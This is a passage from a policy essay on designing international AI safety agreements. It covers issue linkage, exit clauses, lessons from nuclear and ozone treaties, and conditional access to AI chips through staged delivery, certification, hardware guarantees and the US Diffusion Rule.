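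An AI agreement among the United States, China and a third power could run into the same difficulty. If the third power left, the other two might want to relax their limits on AI while keeping their trade deal. Under a compulsory package, relaxing the limits would also end the trade deal, so the third power would have less reason to fear that response. The more important AI is relative to trade, the more this should worry the designers of a package.

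Governments would also have to agree to link the issues. Carraro and Marchiori model this choice for an environmental agreement linked to a technology club. To apply their model to AI safety, suppose every country would join the technology club, but only a few would join a separate safety agreement. A country outside the safety agreement would generally vote for the link only if it would gain more from joining a larger safety agreement than it would lose from having a smaller technology club.

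They also show that the linked agreement can't attract more members than the technology club would have alone. A club that excludes many countries on security grounds would therefore be a poor way to bring countries worldwide into an AI safety agreement.

### Violations that are hard to see

Limão assumes that each government sees what the other has done by the end of every period. That is reasonable for tariffs, since importers notice when they have to pay more, but less so for AI. A government that knows how many chips a rival has may still not know what the rival runs on them or whether it has skipped a test.

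In the linked example, a state that wanted to cheat secretly would violate only the AI agreement, because others would notice a new tariff. It would gain 5 from cheating and lose 7.5 if caught, so the threat deters it only if the chance of detection is at least two in three. Without the link, it would lose only 3 if caught, so even certain detection would not deter it. Linkage can therefore make inspections far more useful, but it can't replace them.

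Linkage also makes mistakes more harmful. If inspectors misread the evidence and accuse an honest state, both countries lose trade worth 3 a period as well as the AI agreement. A government that knows this may ignore doubtful evidence, or even a small violation it is sure about, and a rival that expects such leniency has less to fear from cheating. Limão's model uses a threat to end cooperation permanently, and he acknowledges that governments may not carry out their threats. He notes that if they can use only threats they would carry out, they can typically sustain less cooperation, with or without linkage.

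AI also makes it less safe to assume that a government that cheats can be punished later. A government might believe that a few months' lead would make it so strong that its rival could no longer retaliate effectively. The loss of future trade would then matter little to it, and no realistic trade deal would be large enough to deter it. Linkage is more promising for violations that bring a modest advantage, such as skipping a round of tests.

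### Writing the exit into the agreement

Governments can prepare for a change of mind by agreeing in advance on how the AI commitment may end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement in which China and the members of NATO would limit the computing power used to train a model. Finke expects states to revise their views of AI's risks and benefits faster than their views on most other subjects, and therefore to want a plausible way out. He assumes that states would comply mainly to protect their reputations, so his proposal doesn't depend on trade or any other linked issue.

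None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed sets out criteria for deciding that the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end. Most instead explain how a single state may withdraw. He distinguishes relaxation conditions, which raise the limit on compute, from termination conditions, which end the agreement. Good conditions should depend on the actual danger and be easy to check, but these aims conflict. Everyone can tell when five years have passed, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety research is a better indication of the danger, but governments would find it harder to agree on whether it had happened.

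Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the restrictions. If the parties can't agree on these conditions within five years, they may extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. A state could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He chose four months because that is roughly the fastest anyone has completed a leading data centre, so the signatories would still have time to respond if a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up. He wouldn't include the withdrawal clause if no such country existed.

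An exit clause works better than linkage when the burden is 10, because the state can leave the AI agreement and keep trade. But it doesn't make cheating less attractive. In the first example, a state that cheats on the unlinked AI agreement still gains 5 and loses only 3. A fixed term can even make cheating more attractive, because a state near the end of the agreement has little future cooperation left to lose. Finke notes that developers who expected the limit to lapse would use the remaining time to prepare for a burst of development.

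Negotiators could combine the two tools by withdrawing trade benefits from a state that cheats, while a state that gives proper notice loses only the AI agreement. This would deter secret violations without putting trade at risk every time the technology changes. It would work only if leaving openly brought a much smaller advantage than cheating. In the example, a state that leaves with notice gives up AI cooperation worth 3, so it stays as long as its head start is worth less than 3. Four months' warning would reduce the head start, because the state's rivals could begin preparing at once.

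The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a proper exit. Finke gives withdrawal for extraordinary events a poor rating for verifiability, citing North Korea, whose 2003 departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty many signatories still do not recognise. If one government announces a lawful withdrawal and the other calls it a violation, the trade sanctions may follow anyway.

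## What nuclear and environmental agreements show

Nuclear and environmental agreements are closer to AI safety than textile quotas or farm tariffs, because states give up something useful to reduce a danger that crosses borders. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer differ in which issues their negotiators linked, how closely those issues related to the problem, and how well the agreements fared afterwards.

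### The package at Reykjavik

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a nuclear missile that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. In 1981 President Reagan proposed a "zero option", under which neither side would have missiles of this class, known as intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). The two sides had not agreed by late 1983, when the United States deployed Pershing II missiles in Europe and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks in Geneva.

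Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985 and wanted to end the arms race. In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton use Soviet records, interviews and memoirs to trace what he did next. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in three stages. The first stage would halve the long-range (strategic) arsenals and remove all medium-range missiles from Europe. The plan would also have banned weapons in space. Reagan's written reply in February dealt only with the medium-range missiles, known as intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF).

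Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986, where Gorbachev in effect accepted the zero option. He stopped asking for British and French weapons to count towards the total, and he was willing to cut or even eliminate the Soviet medium-range missiles in Asia. But he offered this only as part of a package that also covered strategic weapons and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to build a defence against ballistic missiles. The Americans wanted a separate agreement on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), and the summit ended without a deal. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Reagan called the package "a major step backward" and said that its aim was to kill SDI.

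The link between missile cuts and limits on SDI was substantive. A state that cuts its missiles has fewer left to get through the other side's defences, so Moscow had a reason to settle both issues together. The package still failed because Reagan would not trade away SDI for anything the Soviets offered, and so adding one closely related issue removed the zone of possible agreement.

The package also made agreement possible within the Soviet government. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, the Soviet Defence Ministry accepted the INF terms at Reykjavik only because the package firmly tied them to limits on strategic and space weapons, a link that American negotiators could see as an obstacle.

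### Why Gorbachev untied it

On 25 February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest allies, urged him in a memorandum to reach a separate agreement on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, agreed the next day, and Gorbachev announced the change on 28 February.

Gorbachev's main goal was to sign a treaty with Reagan that would halve strategic weapons. Yakovlev argued that the two leaders could do so only if they signed an INF agreement first, because a US presidential election was approaching and the Republican right was strong. Savranskaya and Blanton say that this argument persuaded Gorbachev.

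They also describe how Soviet leaders' view of SDI changed. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev still treated it as a possible first-strike weapon. By early 1987 that fear had faded, partly because Soviet scientists such as Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev doubted that the technology could work, and partly because two summits had built some trust. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly released from exile, called for quick progress at a Moscow forum, even if it meant a separate INF deal. The writer Frances FitzGerald credits his speech with ending Soviet insistence on the package, but Savranskaya and Blanton think the internal documents show that others played a larger part.

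Gorbachev later stressed the threat from the Pershing II missiles, telling The Moscow Times (2012) that they could reach Moscow in five minutes and were "like holding a gun to our head." This explains why he wanted an INF treaty even on lopsided terms, but not why he changed course in February 1987, when the missiles had already been in Europe for more than three years. The cost of the arms race to the Soviet economy was also long-standing, so it doesn't explain the timing either.

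Another reading is that American firmness worked. Washington refused the package and eventually got a separate treaty largely on its own terms. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) lists Moscow's decision to untie the package as the first in a series of Soviet moves to meet American demands. But the United States had been firm for years with little result, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought that Reagan's belligerence had only hardened Moscow's position.

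Most likely, Gorbachev had less to lose by untying the package because fear of SDI had weakened, and Yakovlev's argument gave him a reason to do it at once. The Politburo still saw it as a concession. In the transcript of its 26 February meeting, which the National Security Archive has published as *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*, Gorbachev warns that the Geneva talks are reaching a dead end. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, suggests taking the SS-20s out of the package and admits that this would be a step backwards. Historians still have no access to the archives of the Soviet General Staff, so the military's side comes mainly from memoirs and interviews.

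### What the separate treaty achieved

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. The US State Department's history *Milestones* describes it as the first treaty that required the two countries to destroy existing weapons, and the first to provide for extensive verification, including intrusive inspections. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

Gorbachev had to overrule his military to get the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty was to cover only missiles with ranges of 500 kilometres and above, but the Americans insisted on including the Oka, a new Soviet missile with a tested range of 400 kilometres. (Soviet documents that emerged later put its real range at up to 600.) Gorbachev agreed in April 1987, in a meeting from which he had deliberately excluded Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff. The defence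 minister, Sergey Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". In May a West German amateur pilot landed a small plane in central Moscow, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov with someone more loyal. A leader who can't dismiss his opponents may need to win them over with a package that includes gains on other issues.

After signing the separate INF Treaty, Gorbachev did not get the strategic arms treaty he wanted until 1991, when Reagan had already left office. The earlier package may also have helped produce the INF Treaty. The Soviet military had accepted zero INF missiles in return for limits on strategic weapons and SDI. Gorbachev kept that concession when he dropped the conditions, so Washington received it without accepting those limits. Nobody can know whether the military would have agreed to the same terms if he had proposed a separate treaty from the beginning.

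The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Keeping an arms agreement separate on paper doesn't protect it from other disputes. New START, the later treaty on American and Russian strategic weapons, contained no terms on Ukraine, but President Putin gave Western support for Ukraine as his main reason for suspending Russia's participation in February 2023 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Inspections had already stopped, but both countries said they would keep to the limits on warheads. Separation therefore seems to have saved part of the agreement, though without inspections neither side could easily confirm that the other was complying.

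### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is a package of linked commitments. Most of its members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they gained a recognised right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of help with it. The five members that already had nuclear weapons also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

Civilian technology is close to a matched incentive, because reactors and bombs depend on much of the same material and knowledge. This makes the exchange easier to police. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful nuclear energy and inspects nuclear facilities to check that no one is using them for weapons. If it finds a violation, its board can report the state to the UN Security Council, which, unlike the IAEA, can impose sanctions.

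The close match also makes the reward dangerous. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb, so a state that accepts the technology and later breaks its promise starts closer to having one than a state that never received it. Inspections reduce this danger, but they can't erase what the country's engineers have learned.

The disarmament promise is much vaguer. It has no deadline, and no inspector checks whether the nuclear powers are negotiating in good faith. If a country without nuclear weapons thinks they are not doing so, it can complain or leave the treaty, but it has no smaller benefit to withhold from them. More than fifty years later, all five powers still have nuclear weapons, although American and Russian arsenals are far below their Cold War peak. A package can look balanced when governments sign it but still favour the side whose promises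 are harder to measure.

Nearly every country has joined the NPT, and few have built nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and then tested a bomb. It is hard to say how much of the restraint came from the offer of technology, because many members did not want nuclear weapons and others relied on a nuclear-armed ally. Wasil and colleagues nevertheless list benefit-sharing as one way security agreements attract members, and note that the body that polices the chemical weapons ban also supports peaceful chemistry.

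### The Iran deal

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran had been hiding nuclear work. IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had violated its NPT obligations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. After long negotiations, Iran reached a deal in 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and accept extensive inspections, and the other countries agreed to lift economic sanctions in return.

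The deal lifted sanctions that governments had imposed over Iran's nuclear programme. The United States kept others, including some over terrorism and human rights. In one sense the reward was closely tied to the nuclear issue, because it ended a punishment for the same conduct that the deal restricted. But what Iran gained was oil sales and access to banks, which it could use for any purpose.

The deal left out Iran's ballistic missiles and its role in conflicts across the Middle East, which probably made agreement easier to reach. Russia and China could agree with the United States that Iran should not have a nuclear bomb, without having to agree on which side to support in Syria. Iran did not have to bargain over its whole defence policy at once.

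The omissions then became a reason to leave. When the United States withdrew in 2018, the Trump administration argued that the nuclear limits were too weak and that the deal did nothing about missiles or regional conflicts, which the negotiators had set aside to get an agreement. Critics also feared that Iran could cheat despite the inspections. Renewed trade strengthened the objections about missiles and regional conflicts, because the money it brought in could help pay for missiles and militias. The same problem could arise in AI if one country supplied chips in return for safety tests but the agreement did not cover military uses of the chips.

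The United States withdrew before Iran broke the deal. Wasil and colleagues report that the IAEA at first verified Iran's compliance, even after the withdrawal, and that Iran cut back its compliance as American sanctions intensified. UN sanctions returned in September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure for restoring them.

This history suggests that ringfencing an issue constrains only people who agree to keep it separate. A later government may judge a narrow agreement by the whole relationship, and is more likely to do so when the reward helps the other side in areas the agreement leaves out. The history does not prove that a broader deal would have lasted. The negotiators might never have finished one, and the administration also objected to the nuclear terms themselves.

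### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to reduce and later end their use of CFCs and similar substances. Members also stopped trading these substances with countries outside the agreement.

The Montreal Protocol's trade ban applied to the same chemicals that members had committed to limit. Countries outside the protocol could not buy CFCs from members or sell CFCs to them. Each new member made the outside market smaller, which gave the remaining countries more reason to join. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) calls this a tipping situation and cites research by Ulrich Wagner, which found that early adoption by some countries caused others to follow.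 The protocol also took effect only once enough countries had joined, so the first to sign did not risk acting alone.

A trade ban alone would have been hard on poorer countries, which had done little to cause the damage and wanted affordable refrigerators. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund, paid for by richer countries, to cover the extra cost of switching to other substances. China and India, which had stayed out, joined soon afterwards. The fund is a side payment closely tied to the agreement, because it pays for the change the agreement requires.

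According to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*, the protocol has phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Its task was easier than that of many agreements because a small number of companies made most CFCs and found substitutes that customers could afford. The trade ban and the fund worked in these conditions, and nobody can tell how well they would have worked in less favourable ones.

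### From a trade ban to a climate club

Countries trying to limit climate change are similarly tempted to let others bear the cost. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club", whose members would adopt a common carbon price and charge a tariff on imports from countries that stayed out. Whereas the Montreal ban covered the substances that caused the problem, Nordhaus's tariff would cover imports in general, so a furniture maker could lose sales because of its government's energy policy. The tariff is less closely tied to the problem than the Montreal ban, but the penalty can be much heavier.

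His simulations covered carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. According to Barrett and Dannenberg's summary, every country, some countries or none joined the club, depending on the carbon price and the tariff. A low carbon price costs a country little, so a small tariff can be enough to make it join. At $100 a tonne, not every country joined even with the 10 per cent tariff.

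A club could instead reward its members with lower tariffs. Barrett and Dannenberg consider this less controversial but weaker, because tariffs are already low and countries would lose more from an increase than they would gain from a cut.

They also question one of Nordhaus's assumptions, which is that all countries agree beforehand not to retaliate against the club's tariffs. They don't find that promise credible, since a country facing a new tariff usually does better by imposing one of its own. Their model shows what happens if countries do retaliate. It has N identical countries. Each gains α − β by not contributing to the shared goal, and gains b − c for every partner with which it has free trade instead of mutual tariffs. The link can work only if

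(b − c)(N − 1) > α − β.

In words, free trade with everyone has to be worth more than avoiding the cost of contributing. Even then, there are two stable outcomes, one in which everyone joins and one in which nobody does. A country gains by joining only if the number of others that join is more than

(N − 1)/2 + (α − β)/(2(b − c)).

The first term is half of the other countries and the second is always positive, so joining is safer only if a country expects more than half of the others to join. If it thinks each of them is equally likely to join or stay out, staying out is safer.

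### Linking in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with 600 students at two German universities. They played for money in groups of five, and the instructions did not mention trade or climate. In each of 25 rounds, every player handed in a red card, which helped the group, or a black card, which helped only the player. In the unlinked game, players received the full benefit of free trade whatever they did, so they had a reason to play black. In the linked game, players who chose different colours lost the benefit of trading with each other.

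Each group began with five unlinked rounds. It then voted four times on whether to link, and played five rounds after each vote. In one version, a single vote was enough to impose the linked game on everyone, and nobody had to play red. In the other, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it, and those players then had to play red for all five rounds. The researchers set the required number at the tipping point, which was three players when trade was worth a lot and four when it was worth less. The table shows what happened after the last vote.

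| Value of trade | Who could impose the link | Groups that linked | Red cards in linked groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Any one player | 80% | 94% |
| High | Three of five, with commitment | 95% | 99% |
| Low | Any one player | 75% | 72% |
| Low | Four of five, with commitment | 75% | 100% |

When trade was worth less, every group in which one player could impose the link did so at the first vote. But these groups failed to coordinate about half the time, and those that failed rarely recovered. When four votes were needed, only 40 per cent of groups linked at first, but they earned an average of 14 tokens a round, against 10.8 where one player could decide. In another version, a majority could choose the link without committing itself to playing red. That did no better than letting one player decide, so the commitment seems to explain the better results under the four-vote rule. Barrett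 and Dannenberg's *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (2022), the published version of the study, again concludes that unilateral linking is unreliable even in the best case.

Students playing for at most a euro a round are a poor guide to how angry governments behave in a trade war. The players in each group were identical, whereas an AI agreement without the United States or China would achieve much less than one without most other countries. The experiment also guaranteed free trade to groups that did not link, which no government can count on. Still, it supports the idea that states using trade penalties to back an AI agreement should start them only after enough of the important countries have committed.

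### What the cases cannot prove

| Agreement | What the negotiators linked | How closely it matched the problem | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reykjavik package, 1986 | INF, strategic weapons and missile defence | Closely | No agreement |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Each side's missile cuts | The same activity on both sides | Destroyed 2,692 missiles; ended in 2019 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Restraint, civilian technology and disarmament | Closely for technology, loosely for disarmament | Almost universal, with a few serious failures |
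| Iran deal, 2015 | Nuclear limits and sanctions relief | Same cause, but a reward with many uses | The United States left in 2018 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | CFC cuts, a CFC trade ban and money for substitutes | Very closely | Phased out almost all the substances |

The table is only weak evidence for closely matched links, because the Reykjavik package was also closely matched and ended without agreement. The agreements also differ in many other ways. Gorbachev wanted a treaty enough to accept unequal cuts, CFC makers had substitutes, and the United States changed presidents between signing the Iran deal and leaving it. Any of these could have mattered more than the design of the link. These agreements are also not a fair sample, since they are well known partly because of how dramatically they succeeded or failed.

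The INF talks come closest to a controlled comparison, because Reagan and Gorbachev failed to agree on a package of linked issues, then reached an INF agreement on its own fourteen months later. But Soviet views of SDI also changed in between, so separating the issues was not the only difference.

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed a much larger body of evidence, the statistical research on treaties in general. Co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus in *Do international treaties work* that the team searched about 24,000 records. It found 224 relevant studies, 82 of which gave enough detail to combine. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average.

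Barrett and Dannenberg's model offers one possible reason for the difference. A country can withdraw trade benefits from a partner that cheats and keep trading with the rest, but it can't withhold a healthier climate from one country, so cheating on a climate agreement is harder to punish. This is a reason to link climate agreements to trade, but such a link wouldn't necessarily make an environmental or AI agreement as effective as a trade agreement.

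In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that among treaties outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies, showed promise of making treaties more effective, while complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules did not. They also found signs that treaties negotiated among fewer countries had larger effects. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful effects and was associated with more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may have signed human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they would face few consequences for breaking them. A government that offers trade or technology for an AI commitment could likewise end up rewarding signature without compliance if it delivers the whole reward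 at signing.

These averages don't rule out success in a particular case, as the Montreal Protocol shows. "No measurable effect" can also mean that too few good studies exist. The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes the INF Treaty and would exclude an AI treaty between the United States and China. It compared enforcement, complaints, oversight and transparency, but did not test whether linking issues makes a treaty work better.

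## Making access to AI technology depend on how it is used and secured

A supplier of AI technology can release chips, models or expert help in stages, and make each stage depend on how the recipient has secured and used what it already has. A supplier that delivered everything at signing would have nothing left to withhold if the recipient broke its word. Staged release is the closest AI equivalent of a matched incentive, because a state that misuses the technology risks losing it.

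### From offer to suspension

Suppose a government wants 100,000 advanced chips for a national data centre, and the supplier offers them in four yearly batches of 25,000. In return, the buyer agrees to keep the chips at a named site, report who uses them and let inspectors count those already delivered before each new batch ships. If chips are missing, deliveries stop until the buyer accounts for them.

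The threat weakens with every delivery. A buyer that cheats after the first batch gives up 75,000 chips, but one that cheats after the fourth gives up only repairs, software updates and the chance to buy the next generation. To keep the deterrent, the supplier always needs something more to deliver. Renting out computing power avoids this problem because providers can grant, adjust or withdraw access to cloud computing as needed, as Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) note in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. A buyer that rents 100,000 chips in a foreign data centre can lose access to all of them in an afternoon, which is one reason governments prefer to own theirs.

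The supplier also has to be able to check that the condition is being met. Counting chips is easier than detecting a skipped test, so security conditions, which cover theft, resale and who may use the chips, are much easier to verify than safety conditions, which cover testing and restricting the models. But a state can meet every security condition and still train a dangerous model.

The agreement should also set out how a buyer can regain access. If nothing the buyer does will restart deliveries, it has no reason to correct the violation or limit how it uses the chips it already has.

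### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most developed plan for attaching conditions to trade in AI. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, not individual companies or projects. Its officials would check whether a country's regulations met shared minimum standards and whether the country enforced them. Members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. Certification could require countries to adopt both bans, so each new member would add to the pressure on those outside.

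The plan borrows from existing bodies that regulate civil aviation and shipping and combat money laundering. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start with a very partial consensus on standards and let trade draw in the rest. If the first members include the countries that make the chips, this starting point fits Barrett and Dannenberg's finding that trade penalties work more reliably once enough participants have committed.

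Countries that regulate AI would gain because their companies would no longer lose sales to competitors with laxer rules. Countries outside the organisation could gain access to chips by adopting its standards. Everyone would have to trust both the organisation's inspectors and each member's regulators, since the organisation certifies the regulators and leaves them to supervise the companies.

The export ban closely matches the problem and is fairly practical, because few companies make advanced chips. The import ban is harder to apply. A customs laboratory can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but a car designed with the help of an uncertified AI system looks like any other car. Once most manufacturers use AI somewhere, officials would have to let most violations through or block a large share of trade. Blocking that much trade would make the ban resemble Nordhaus's general tariff more than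 the narrow Montreal ban.

The plan would also be hard to enforce if a large member failed to meet the standards. To decertify the United States or China, the other members would have to give up much of their own trade, so they would be tempted to certify the country anyway. The proposal also excludes systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes, which its designers think need a separate approach. A certified country could therefore import chips under civilian rules and later move them to a military programme, unless the standards also covered where the chips were kept.

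### Sharing knowledge with a rival

Under certification, a group of members grants access to outsiders. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether two competitors could make a similar bargain without an organisation to enforce it.

In their model, each state decides in every period whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Ordinary discoveries bring modest benefits, but at a point neither state can predict, one more discovery produces "transformative AI". From then on, the winner gains a fixed amount in every period and the other state loses a fixed amount.

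Under the bargain, the lagging state stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard starts researching, they return to competing without sharing. Both can gain, because the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first and the laggard gets tested technology without paying for research. Accidents also become rarer because only one state is experimenting.

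In the model, whether the bargain holds depends on how many discoveries the laggard is behind. With one set of values, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. At a gap of two, both states cooperate. At three or more, the leader stops sharing because it no longer fears being overtaken. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that a laggard would race however far behind it was. If they are worth little, a distant laggard gives up even if the leader shares nothing.

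Surprisingly, higher stakes can make the bargain easier to reach. In the example above, the loser of the race loses 4 each period. When Stafford and Trager lower that to 1, cooperation is impossible whatever the gap between the two sides. The laggard would accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader has so little to lose from a race that it won't give anything up to avoid one.

Knowledge is sometimes a better reward than money for a laggard that agrees not to race. If the leader pays cash, the gap grows until the laggard is too far behind to credibly threaten to race, and the leader stops paying. A laggard that foresees this will resume racing before then, and a leader that foresees that will stop paying even earlier, so the agreement unravels. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to retaliate. Its advantage over cash is greatest when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative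 AI is still far away. Under other conditions, only cash works.

The bargain can also hold when monitoring is poor. In one extension of the model, the laggard can research in secret. In another, the leader can hide its discoveries, and it hands over one item on a fixed schedule. The states can still cooperate in both extensions for some parameter values. But only one state can hide its work in each extension, whereas two AI powers might both be able to hide theirs.

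The harder problem is that the laggard agrees to lose the race for good, and the leader doesn't share the final discovery. A government would have to believe it could live with its rival's dominance, and it would be relying on a partner that no longer had a reason to be generous. The leader makes no promise about safety. Stafford and Trager leave safety spending out of their model, though they expect less competition to reduce the pressure to cut corners. The parties would also need a boundary between the technology the laggard may have and the technology it must not pursue. Nuclear negotiators could use the level of uranium enrichment, but in AI the same chips and training methods are used for both.

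### What a supplier can take back

Dennis and colleagues consider a wider group of recipients, including poorer countries with no prospect of leading in AI. They define benefit sharing as efforts to speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits. They sort the options into the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the money AI earns. Their reasons for sharing include development, national self-determination, and the possibility of making access conditional on taking part in international safety efforts. If access is conditional, it matters a great deal whether the supplier can take the benefit back.

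| What the supplier shares | Can it withdraw the benefit? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that the recipient owns | Only future deliveries and support | The recipient may resell them or change their use |
| Rented cloud computing | Yes, quickly | The recipient depends on the supplier's goodwill |
| A model that users reach online | Yes, quickly | The recipient has little control over the model |
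| A model that users can download | No | Others can copy it and remove its safeguards |
| Money | Only future payments | The recipient may spend it on anything |

The benefits that are easiest to withdraw leave the recipient most exposed. If a country runs its hospitals and tax offices on a foreign AI service, the supplier can press it for concessions unrelated to AI. This is hold-up, or exploiting another party's dependence on an agreement to extract something else. Dennis and colleagues describe how it could develop from an arrangement that was fair at first. They also describe a supplier that puts new controls on technology the market would otherwise have spread, then offers to ease them in return for a deal that mainly preserves its own lead. As with Leebron's point about the status quo, the two sides would disagree about whether that offer is an incentive or a punishment.

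A recipient might accept the risk if the agreement listed the only grounds for suspension and let someone other than the supplier decide whether they applied. Some proposals go further and give the technology to a joint body. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) discusses a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to underserved countries. This would reduce any one supplier's power to cut a country off, but the leading states would have to give the body technology worth distributing. Dennis and colleagues doubt that they would do so when AI matters most strategically.

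The reward may also be worth less than the supplier thinks. Dennis and colleagues observed in early 2025 that most of the world could already use free, downloadable models close to the leading ones. A country won't accept burdensome rules for access to something it can download. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, so model access alone would do little for them.

Some help is better given without conditions. The United States shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China's, because a collision in orbit would endanger American satellites too. A supplier may likewise benefit when others use its tools for testing AI models or defending against cyberattacks. If so, withholding them to win a concession is what Oye calls extortion, and it leaves the supplier less safe during the bargaining.

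### Chips that can prove what they have done

Few governments would let foreign inspectors watch what their chips are computing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a proposed technical alternative, in which each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a small second processor. This processor could let others verify what the chip had done and what it would or wouldn't do in future. Depending on the design, it could confirm that a data centre had followed agreed rules for training a model, or block a job that broke them.

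The exporter could then sell chips and still keep track of how buyers used them, and the importer could show that it was complying without giving access to its files. In principle, this would make a safety condition almost as easy to check as a security condition.

Both sides would first have to trust the device. The importer may worry that the exporter has a hidden way to spy on the chips or shut them down, and the exporter may worry that the importer will break the enclosure open. Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways to build trust, including an open design that experts from every country could review. States that can't cooperate that closely could use two guarantee processors, each made by a different bloc, and have the device lock itself if their outputs didn't match. They would still need an enclosure that both sides trusted to protect the mechanism that compares the outputs.

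Someone would also have to watch the factories. One of the proposed checks is to pull random chips from the production line and examine them closely. If inspectors sample a share p of all chips, and n of the chips are compromised, the probability that at least one compromised chip is in the sample is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one chip in a thousand is sampled, the chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised chips is 63 per cent, assuming that a close examination always reveals the fault. The chance falls to about 10 per cent for a batch of 100 and 0.1 per cent for a single chip. Sampling at this rate would be reasonable protection against a state secretly training a large model, which would take a great many chips, but poor protection against theft of a finished model, for which Aarne and Petrie think one compromised device might be enough. Their plan therefore adds other protections, such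 as guards, tamper-evident shipping and national intelligence agencies looking for cheating.

A government could also stockpile chips without the device, or make more in an undeclared factory, and train a forbidden model on them. A worldwide rule on training would therefore require states to have a register of chip factories, powerful chips and large data centres. They would need much less for a narrower bargain in which a supplier only wants to know how a buyer uses one shipment.

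### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published a regulation, usually called the Diffusion Rule, that tried to set conditions on access to AI chips across most of the world. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains how it divided countries into three groups. A small number of close allies faced almost no restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained cut off. All other countries, a large middle group, could buy American chips within limits.

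Each middle-group country could import up to the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100s, then a standard chip for training advanced AI, between 2025 and 2027. The cap doubled if its government signed an agreement with Washington. Data centre companies could exceed the caps if they met strict security standards and reported extensively. American companies also had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States. A trusted cloud provider could place no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power in the middle group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one of those countries. Much of the world still could not host the largest data centres. The rule also controlled the export of model weights, the numbers a developer would need to copy an advanced model.

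This was close to the sequence of offer, condition and verification, with a larger allowance as the reward for better security, but it had gaps. A company could buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and the Carnegie Endowment warned that someone could set up several shell companies to buy more. Thirty of them could buy 51,000 chips in a year, slightly more than the basic cap for a country over three years. The Carnegie Endowment proposed cutting the threshold to about 300.

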